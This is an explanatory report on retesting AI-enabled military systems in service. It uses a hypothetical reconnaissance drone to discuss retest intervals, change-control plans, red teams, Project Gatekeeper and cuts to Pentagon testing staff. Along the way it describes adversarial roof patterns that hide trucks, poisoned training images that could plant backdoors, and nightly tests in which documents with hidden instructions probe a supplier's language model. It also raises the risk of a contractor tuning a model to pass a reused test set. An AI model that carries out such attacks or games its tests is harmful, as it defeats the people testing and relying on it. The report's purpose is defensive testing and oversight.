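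A certificate that depends on a new test can still add to it, for example by letting other people rely on the result. If six organisations want to use the drone, a certificate from a body they all trust may save each of them from examining the full test report. The DoD encourages this kind of reuse by asking organisations to accept one another's security assessments.

Another benefit of a certificate is that a lapse may stop a contract or ground an aircraft, whereas a programme manager can put a disappointing test report aside for a while. A certificate can also cover things an attack on the drone would not reveal, such as whether the contractor trains its staff and controls who can change the images.

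The need for independent testing does not by itself justify requiring a certificate. The FDA asks manufacturers to state in their test reports who carried out a security test and how independent the testers were of the developers, and to supply the original report if a third party did the test. A programme can demand the same from its testers without involving a certifying body.

Certification also has drawbacks. Assessors can be scarce, as the DoD acknowledged when it suspended the second phase of its contractor certification scheme. Standards take time to write, so a certificate may confirm only that a system resists older attacks. A certificate for one version of a model could also lapse every time the contractor retrains it. Incremental certification, which approves a change without recertifying the whole system, would help, but in their plan for European defence, Sofia and colleagues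 do not expect a demonstration until between 2027 and 2029.

Certifying the contractor's process instead of each model is one way around the last problem. The certificate would confirm that the contractor gives every version to independent testers, that those testers add new attacks each time, and that no version that fails enters service. Under the DoD's continuous authorisation, assessors similarly examine the development platform, the processes and the team's skills. Such a certificate might reasonably last three years. It would not show that the April model had passed, so the user would still need that model's test report.

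Scheduled recertification of the drone is hard to justify while only one force uses it. Its commander needs current test results, and the authorising official can already act on them. The case for a schedule would be stronger if allies bought the drone or the standard changed.

### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

Medical regulators have faced a problem much like the one raised by the drone's quarterly updates. A company that sells software for reading X-rays may want to retrain it regularly, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. If each review took longer than the interval between versions, patients would always get an old model.

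The solution is a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator approves together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it should have these parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
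- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance describes the plans the same way.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The manufacturer will usually have to go back to the FDA to change the plan itself.

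If a manufacturer releases a retrained model that misses the plan's pass mark, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A military programme has no outside regulator with such powers. The nearest equivalent is an authorising official who has agreed in writing to withdraw the ATO if the programme breaks its plan.

A plan for the drone might allow the contractor to retrain the model every quarter on new images of the same types of vehicle in the same region. A new version would enter service only if it found at least 88% of vehicles in the independent test set and passed the roof-pattern trial. Otherwise, the drone would keep the previous version. A new camera or a move to another continent would fall outside the plan and need the official's review. The contractor would know in advance how routine updates would be handled,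 and the official would no longer have to judge each quarter whether the risk had changed.

Some features of the FDA's approach would not transfer well to military systems. The FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of their planned changes and test methods. This helps doctors, but publishing the same information about a military system would also help an enemy. Reusing one test set is also riskier when a new model arrives every three months. After several rounds of pass and fail results, the contractor could tune the model to the test set without ever seeing an image from it, so government testers would have to replace some of the images regularly.

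These plans govern changes that the manufacturer makes, so they don't cover new attacks. The FDA deals with attacks in its separate cybersecurity guidance, which recommends the regular testing described earlier. American law also requires manufacturers of internet-capable devices to release repairs for known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, and to repair critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible outside that cycle. The FDA has therefore kept fixed dates for security, with an added trigger for emergencies, even though it has a detailed system for pre-agreed changes.

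The FDA's testing recommendation is not binding and was written for medical devices. Its example of annual testing may be too infrequent for a system that a foreign army is actively trying to defeat. The drone's programme needs a way to work out its own interval.

### Calculating an interval for the drone

Frequent retests cost more money, while infrequent ones leave the drone exposed for longer. A simple model can balance the two. It uses the following quantities:

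- *T* is the time between retests, in years.
- *C* is the cost of one retest.
- *r* is the number of effective new attacks that arrive each year, on average.
- *L* is the cost of a year of undetected exposure.
- *p* is the probability that a retest catches a failure that already exists.

Retests cost *C*/*T* a year. A new attack arrives, on average, halfway between two retests, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 before testers have a chance to catch it. If they miss it, it survives for another full interval. Testers need 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average exposure is *T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T*, which simplifies to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). Multiplying this by the number of attacks per year and the cost of exposure gives the total:

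> Yearly cost ≈ *C*/*T* + *rLT*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at:

> *T* = √(*C* / (*rL*(1/*p* − 1/2)))

As an invented example, suppose an effective new attack on the drone arrives every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), a retest costs $200,000, and a year of undetected exposure costs $5 million. The cost of exposure would have to reflect both the harm from a missed convoy and the chance that the enemy uses the attack.

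| | Every failure caught (*p* = 1) | Half of failures caught (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Yearly cost at the best interval | $1.0 million | $1.7 million |
| Yearly cost of retesting every three months | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Yearly cost of never retesting, over three years | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

The last row needs a separate calculation, because an attack that nobody looks for stays effective until the end of the period. The average exposure over three years is 3 − (1 − e^(−1.5))/0.5, or about 1.45 years. At $5 million per year of exposure, that comes to $7.2 million over the period, or $2.4 million a year.

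A retest every three months is close to the best choice in both columns, and the drone already gets a new model every three months. The programme could therefore test each new model on delivery, using the old attacks and some new ones, which would combine the change trigger with the fixed date. It should keep the retest date even if a delivery is late or the contract ends, because the enemy will still be working on new attacks.

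Other properties would have different intervals. In a hypothetical case, a test of whether specialists can extract the model from a captured drone might cost $400,000, an effective new extraction method might arrive every five years, and a year of exposure to it might cost $2 million. The best interval would then be about 17 months if the test caught every failure and about 10 months if it caught half, so testing once a year would be sensible.

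#### What the calculation assumes

The formula is accurate only if *r* times *T* is small, so that a second attack rarely arrives before testers have dealt with the first. Otherwise it counts some periods of exposure twice. This changes the table only modestly. An exact calculation gives best intervals of 5.2 and 3.3 months, with costs of about $0.97 million and $1.6 million. But the error grows quickly for long intervals. For a yearly retest that catches half of failures, the formula gives almost $4 million a year, which is more than the cost of never retesting. Adding up the exposure directly over three years, with retests after the first and second years, gives about $1.8 million.

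The formula also assumes that the programme repairs every failure immediately. If a repair took two months and the drone flew as usual in the meantime, the yearly cost would rise by about $420,000. The best interval between tests would stay the same, because testing more often wouldn't shorten the repair. The added cost would probably be lower in practice, because a commander who knew about the weakness could have an analyst watch every video in full.

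A more serious problem is that nobody has measured *r*. The drone's retests would provide evidence only slowly. Even if they caught every failure, the programme would need about six years without finding an effective new attack before it could claim with 95% confidence that such attacks arrive less than once every two years on average. By then the rate might have changed, particularly if AI makes attacks easier to develop.

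The best interval varies inversely with the square root of *r*, so a large error in the estimate causes a smaller error in the schedule. If attacks arrived four times as often as assumed, the best interval with perfect retests would fall from 4.8 months to 2.4. If they arrived a quarter as often, it would rise to 9.6 months. In either case, a programme that kept to 4.8 months would pay about 25% more than necessary. A rough estimate of *r* is therefore enough to choose between quarterly and yearly retests, though not between four months and five.

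A fixed date could also let the contractor prepare for the retest. The programme could vary each interval by up to a month in either direction, which would raise the average exposure only from 2.40 to about 2.43 months, but keeping the new attacks secret would matter more.

#### Why repeating old attacks is not enough

A programme can influence *p* more than any other quantity, and the easiest way to lower it is to run the same test every time. If the enemy has invented an eleventh roof pattern, repeating the ten old ones against an unchanged model will reveal this only by luck.

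With *p* at or near zero, scheduled retests give no protection against new attacks. A programme that retested every 4.8 months in this way would spend $500,000 a year on tests and still face the same $2.4 million annual cost of exposure as a programme that never retests, for a total of $2.9 million. It might be even worse off than that, because a commander who sees many passes in a row may trust the drone more.

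The formula gives unreasonable results in this situation. If *p* were 2%, it would give a retest every two weeks, at a total cost of about $10 million a year. It assumes each retest has an independent 2% chance, but a red team that did not think of a technique in January will probably not think of it two weeks later. The same problem could affect the column for *p* = 0.5. If testers always miss the same failures, retesting more often will not find them, and the programme would do better to bring in a different red team.

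Old attacks are still worth repeating when the model changes, because *p* may be close to one for a loss of resistance to them. A scheduled retest also needs new attacks, because its main purpose is to find attacks that did not exist at the last test.

It can therefore be better to spend more on each retest than to retest more often. Suppose the programme could raise *p* from 0.5 to 1 by doubling the cost of a retest to $400,000, perhaps by hiring specialists to design new patterns. The best interval would lengthen from 2.8 months to 6.8, and the total cost would fall from $1.7 million to $1.4 million a year. No real red team catches everything, but in this example, retesting less often with more inventive attackers would protect the drone better.

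## Carrying out retests on systems in service

Besides a three-month interval and a list of triggers for retesting, the drone's programme needs to know which tests to run and what to do with the results. The table shows a possible plan, which the authorising official would approve before the first operational flight. In the table, "stored images" are a fixed collection of several thousand pictures, some with roof patterns, that testers can run through the drone's software in minutes.

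| Trigger | What to rerun | New attacks to add | Old evidence to reuse | Who decides whether the drone flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model from a routine retraining | Independent test set, stored images and roof-pattern trial | Patterns designed against the new model | Tests of the radio link, ground station and crew's recovery drill | Programme manager if it passes; otherwise the official |
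| New source of training images | Trial of the contractor's data checks, before training; then the new-model tests | Poisoned images sent through the new source | Checks on suppliers that have not changed | Official |
| Software patch | Flaw scan and stored images | Other ways to exploit the repaired flaw | Roof-pattern trial, if the outputs are identical | Programme manager; the official if outputs differ |
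| New sensor or theatre | Accuracy tests and roof-pattern trial in the new conditions | Local camouflage; glare or other interference with the new sensor | Network tests and recovery drill, if the crew and equipment are the same | Official, after consulting the commander |
| Newly published attack | Tests of any property the attack might defeat | The published attack and versions adapted to the drone | Results for other properties | Official, if the attack works on a copy |
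| Incident | Tests of the property that failed, on the exact version involved | A reconstruction of the incident, with variations | Only results that the incident does not put in doubt | Official |
| Latest date: three months after the last roof-pattern retest, or a year after the last extraction test | The test that is due | Attacks invented since the last retest | Results whose assumptions still hold | Programme manager if it passes; otherwise the official |

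New training images have a separate row because testers have to check them before the contractor uses them. After training, the testers would have to look for any backdoor in the finished model, which is much harder.

After a patch, testers should run the stored images through the drone's own image-processing software. If they fed the images straight into the model, they would miss a change in how a driver scales them. Identical outputs mean the patch has probably not affected the roof-pattern result.

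Many published attacks will not work on the drone. A specialist can try each one on a copy of the model in a day or two, while the commander receives a warning. If an attack works, the official should restrict the drone at once, without waiting for a full flight trial.

### Deciding which old evidence still applies

Repeating every test after every change would be slow. Under the incremental certification that Sofia and colleagues propose, engineers re-evaluate only the arguments that depend on the part of the system that changed. This requires records that link each requirement to the design, the tests and the conclusions drawn from them, so that software can list what a change affects. People stay involved, partly so that somebody is accountable for the result.

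For the drone, testers could list the assumptions behind each result. The roof-pattern result depends on a particular model file, confidence threshold, camera, region and season. The recovery drill result depends on a particular crew, ground station and reloading procedure. When the April model arrives, it invalidates an assumption behind the roof-pattern result but none behind the drill result, so testers repeat only the roof-pattern trial. The programme should treat a result as expired if nobody recorded its assumptions.

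The tools for retesting systems in service are not yet proven in weapons. Sofia and colleagues place them at level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, based on civilian work. One tool produces a timestamped record of the evidence each time engineers patch a system.

Incremental certification also depends on dividing a system into parts with known connections. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, a presentation from Virginia Tech, caution that an AI-enabled system may not divide in this way, because some behaviour emerges only from the whole. Retraining the recognition model, for example, can change any of its parameters, and nobody can pick out the ones that deal with painted roofs and confirm that they are unchanged. Testers therefore cannot simply apply the January model's results to the April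 model, but they can reuse the images, patterns, flight plans and simulator.

The Virginia Tech strategy arranges testing in layers. The lowest is the usual hardware and software testing for the type of equipment. Above it are tests of the learning components, then tests of how the AI works with other systems and people, and finally a schedule suited to how fast the system and its surroundings change. Lanus and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on what has changed without neglecting established practice. A new AI model for a drone would need tests of the model and of the analyst's work with it, but not another vibration test of the airframe.

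The strategy also matches the test schedule to the type of system. A static system is tested once, at the end of development, a periodically updated system at fixed intervals, and a system that learns in use almost continuously. Faults get through if updates come more often than tests. If the drone received a new model every quarter but was tested once a year, three out of four models would enter service untested. Even a static system needs more than one test if an enemy is working on new attacks. The strategy is an outline and includes no results from a real programme.

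#### Combining old and new results

Adding new flights to old ones could save money, but the combined result is valid only if both models have the same escape rate, which the retest is supposed to check. Suppose the January model let no trucks escape in 299 passes, and the April model lets none escape in 100. The combined 399 passes give a 95% upper bound on the escape rate of about 0.75%, which meets the 1% requirement. The April model's own 100 passes give a bound of about 3%.

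Old material is more useful for comparing the two models. Testers could run both on the same 10,000 simulated pictures of patterned trucks and look only at the pictures on which the models disagree. If the April model misses 40 trucks that the January model found, and finds 15 that the January model missed, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand times. The testers would have good reason, before anyone flies, to think the new model is worse. An even split would be reassuring only about the patterns in those pictures.

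The Pentagon's operational testers also want to reuse more evidence. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to draw on data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use in the field. The office also wants programmes to build diagnostics into their software, which could reveal faults sooner. Data from real missions would help the drone's testers judge whether their test images still resemble what the camera records. Contractors' results are weaker evidence, because contractors benefit when their systems pass.

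DOT&E insists that testers keep validating simulations against physical tests, and the drone's quarterly flights let them do so. If the simulator predicts that patterns will hide 0.5% of trucks, but they hide three in the first 100 passes, the testers should stop relying on the simulator until they know why. If the prediction were correct, patterns would hide three or more trucks in 100 passes less than 2% of the time.

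### When a retest fails

A failed retest can mean very different things for a commander. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a truck is on a certain road, and the drone normally reports 90% of trucks and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that a truck is there falls to 2.4%. If roof patterns hide 3% of the trucks it would otherwise report, the chance falls to 3.1% instead, and the commander's decision would probably be the same. But if the enemy has painted every truck with a pattern that always hides it from the drone, the chance stays at 20% when the drone reports nothing.

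In either case, grounding the drone may not be the safest choice. Safety engineers have traditionally designed systems to halt when conditions go beyond those tested. Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence it is often better for a system to continue in a degraded state, because inaction can itself be a mission failure.

This favours restricting use as the first response in combat, because a restriction takes effect within hours and keeps the functions that still work. The official could let the crew act on the drone's reports of trucks but forbid anyone to call a road clear without watching the video. If the model had become useless, the crew could switch it off and use the drone as an ordinary camera. But restrictions depend on tired people following them, and an analyst who has to watch every video can handle fewer drones.

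Returning to an earlier model takes minutes if the ground station has kept a copy. This makes sense if the April model introduced the weakness, but it does not help if a new attack also defeats the January model, so testers should first try the attack on that model. The January model may also fail to recognise a vehicle the enemy has introduced since, and it may not have been tested with a camera update installed in March. Sofia and colleagues recommend tracking which combinations of software, model and hardware have valid evidence, and installing an update only if the resulting combination does. The same rule should apply to returning to an earlier model.

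Repair can remove the weakness, but it is usually the slowest response. The contractor has to retrain the model, and testers have to run all the new-model tests, including patterns they have withheld from the contractor. When a unit needs the drone urgently, the programme may be tempted to skip those tests. Skipping them could replace a weakness the crew knows how to work around with one that nobody knows about. It is usually better to restrict the drone until the contractor has repaired the model and testers have completed the tests.

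Withdrawing the ATO stops the whole drone, including the camera, because the ATO covers the infrastructure layer. That is excessive for a fault confined to the model. Withdrawal is justified when the drone endangers more than its own mission, for example if an attacker could use it to enter a network that other units share. The case for withdrawal is also stronger when the commander has another way to watch the road.

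Other systems call for different choices. If an armed drone's new model mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, the official should immediately stop it from selecting targets, even if the unit wanted to keep using it. A crewed aircraft may still need a failing function in flight, so its programme needs a tested fallback before the first retest.

The programme should settle these choices in advance. A commander in combat may want to accept a risk that the official would refuse in peacetime, so the retest plan should state who can accept such a risk at short notice, for how long, and who must be told.

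### Finding enough testers

The drone needs at least four retests a year. If each retest took a red team three weeks, 20 similar systems would need 240 team-weeks a year, which would fully occupy six teams working 40 weeks each.

The DoD is already short of such people. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, calls for more operational testers, cyber assessment teams and red teams to meet growing demand. It adds that evaluating AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics.

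In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth called the work to be cut redundant and non-essential, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

The office has since recovered some of the posts. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 posts in January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program, the most relevant part of the office here, fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine. The breakdown totals only 89 posts before the cuts, so it apparently omits some of the 126.

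The number of authorised posts does not show how many experienced staff the office has. The staff who remained told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, although part of the drop came from programmes merging or ending.

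DOT&E mainly oversees tests that the military services carry out, so the cuts make it less likely that an independent expert will notice a weak test, but they do not directly remove the red team that would attack the drone. A drone bought through the faster acquisition route might have no independent expert watching its tests. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some of its staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live fire tests.

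In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workforce and workload. Congress has required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The two Democrats who wrote the letter oppose the cuts but take most of their figures from GAO. They write that by August the DoD had addressed none of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025, which included involving testers earlier and testing iteratively with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a system. According to GAO, the DoD had agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

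Learning from other programmes' tests has also become harder. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a group that monitors government. The DoD called this a measure to strengthen operational security. Anyone who had the addresses could still reach the files on the website on 17 August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress have demanded an explanation. An enemy could learn something from such reports, but the public versions were unclassified, and a programme manager or an ally could use them to avoid repeating a mistake.

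Programmes have too few testers to retest everything. The drone's programme could automate the tests that use stored images and simulated attacks, and leave the red team to invent new attacks. The DoD should assign its scarce teams first to the systems whose undetected failure would do the most harm.

### Systems that are deployed or out of contact

A drone at a forward base cannot return to a test range every three months. Testers can instead attack an identical drone at home, but they need to know that it is identical. The crew could run a few hundred stored images through the deployed drone and compare its outputs with those of the drone at home. A difference might reveal an old model file or a changed threshold. If the crew also places printed pictures in front of the camera, the comparison might reveal a worn lens.

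Results and updates also have to reach the unit. Sofia and colleagues note that jamming or terrain can cut military links for seconds to hours, and that ordinary connections may then fail without warning. They describe networks in which each node stores data and passes it on when a link returns. Switching between this method and normal real-time communication is still an unsolved problem. If a repaired model cannot reach a drone, or the drone's monitoring data cannot reach the people responsible for it, the evidence for the drone's security goes out of date.

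A simpler solution for the drone is to send a signed model file on a memory device with the next supply delivery. The crew would check the signature and run the stored images before flying. Delivery could take weeks, so an urgent warning should go separately in a short radio message naming the affected version and the new restriction.

The plan also has to cover a unit that has received no word by the latest date. Shutting the drone down automatically would be dangerous, because an enemy could ground the fleet by jamming its links until the date passed. The ground station could instead apply a restriction that the official approved in advance, such as requiring an analyst to confirm that a road is clear. Sofia and colleagues recommend bounded, cautious fallback behaviour of this sort for AI that loses contact with its operators, with control returned when the link comes back.

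### Models that a supplier controls

If the ground station rents its language model from a commercial supplier, some of the retest plan no longer works. The supplier holds the weights, so the testers cannot examine the model's internals or confirm which version they attacked. Once the supplier retires a version, the programme cannot return to it.

The DoD increasingly depends on such suppliers. Vincent reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025, and that in May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies to deploy their models on classified networks. Updates may be easier to notice on a closed network if somebody has to bring in each new version.

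Since the supplier may not announce an update, the programme should test more often than it would test its own model. Lanus and colleagues recommend recording a baseline and keeping a long enough history to detect drift. For example, the ground station could send the model 200 documents with hidden instructions every night. If the model normally follows the instructions in about four, it would follow them in 12 or more by chance less than once in a thousand nights, so that result should trigger a full retest. The programme should replace some of the documents regularly, in case the supplier sees them and tunes the model to them.

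A Senate bill proposed in October 2026 would give the DoD more information. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote it to apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue the rules. Companies would then have to report:

- their security practices, and who has access to model weights and training;
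- national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

These reports would be useful triggers for retests. If a supplier disclosed that its model had evaded safeguards, the drone's programme could retest within days instead of waiting for a failure of its own. But the reporting triggers that Vincent describes do not include routine updates, which can weaken a model without any incident or known vulnerability. The $100 million threshold could also exclude a small company that adapts a public model for the ground station.

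The contract can fill these gaps whether or not the bill passes. It could require 30 days' notice of any change to the model or the software that runs it, access to the old version for 90 days after the change, and permission for red teams to attack both versions. A large supplier may refuse to keep an old version running for one customer. The programme would then have to choose between a less capable model that it can run itself and a better one that it cannot stop the supplier from changing.

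A programme should also prepare for losing its model altogether. In 2026, a dispute over restrictions on military use of Anthropic's Claude models badly damaged the company's relationship with the DoD, and the May agreements left Anthropic out. A programme that has already tested a second supplier's model can switch to it without putting an untested model into service.

### What Project Gatekeeper automates

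The US Army is trying to automate part of this work through Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026. A company submits its code to an Army platform, which checks it automatically, and code that passes can move into a secure Army environment. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army aims to assess and accredit code in minutes instead of months, even before the company has a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said the alternative was not knowing how companies' code reached the Army.

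The checks run in isolated enclaves that keep the code away from operational data, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). At launch, only companies with a DoD access card could log in. The Army planned to admit others through the government's public sign-in service.

Gatekeeper launched without the most advanced AI models, although early descriptions emphasised AI scanning. Harper (2026), in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*, reports that on 20 November Chiulli expected to add them in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's. The Army is still working out what these models should check, because conventional tools already do much of the scanning. Chiulli is also asking the other services to accept Gatekeeper's results so that they do not have to build their own systems.

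For the drone, Gatekeeper could help most with software patches. The contractor could submit a new version of the ground station's code and learn of a known flaw the same day.

Gatekeeper checks software, and none of its published descriptions includes an attack on a trained model. Using AI to scan code is different from testing an AI component. Passing Gatekeeper therefore covers only part of one row of the retest plan, and the programme remains responsible for the stored images and the roof-pattern trial.

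The Army does not appear to have published any results. The important figures would be how many serious flaws the system misses, how much sound code it rejects and how much time it saves. The Army could measure the first by submitting programs in which its own red team had planted flaws. A fast check that missed a third of those flaws would still be useful as a first filter, but it would be a poor basis for an ATO.

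Immediate feedback also creates a risk, because an attacker who gained access as a supplier could submit malicious code, see why it failed and alter it until it passed. Opening the system to more companies would make this easier to attempt. Chiulli wants only the company that submitted the code to see the logs of its weaknesses, which protects honest suppliers from leaks. The Army should still record how often each company fails, and why, and examine any code that passes after many small changes.

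### Signs of an empty retest

A programme can follow the whole retest plan and still learn nothing. The easiest sign of this to spot is the same list of attacks as in the previous retest. The test report should record when the red team designed each attack and which attempts failed. A stronger check is to include a model with a known weakness among those tested, without telling the testers which model it is. If that model passes, the retest cannot be relied on to find a real failure of the same kind.

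Another sign is a difference between the drone the testers attacked and the drones in service. The contractor may have prepared the test copy carefully, with the latest patches and the right confidence threshold, while units in the field may have changed theirs. Inspectors should compare the test copy with drones picked at random. If 10% of a large fleet had a wrong setting, checking 22 drones would find at least one with that setting about 90% of the time.

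The last sign is that the results never change a decision. DTE&A, the DoD's office for developmental testing, expects programmes to use the results of government cyber tests in decisions about risk and authorisation. An auditor could look for a retest that led to a restriction, a repair or the lifting of an old restriction, and check whether each report arrived before technicians loaded the new model. The official could also write down before each retest what would happen if the drone failed it. If the drone would fly as before, the programme should spend the money on something else.

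A long run of successful trials is also suspicious. Even a drone with a true escape rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the requirement, would have only about a 3% chance of completing 12 quarterly trials of 299 passes each without an escape. Three years without an escape would therefore suggest either that the drone's true escape rate is even lower or that the test has become too easy.
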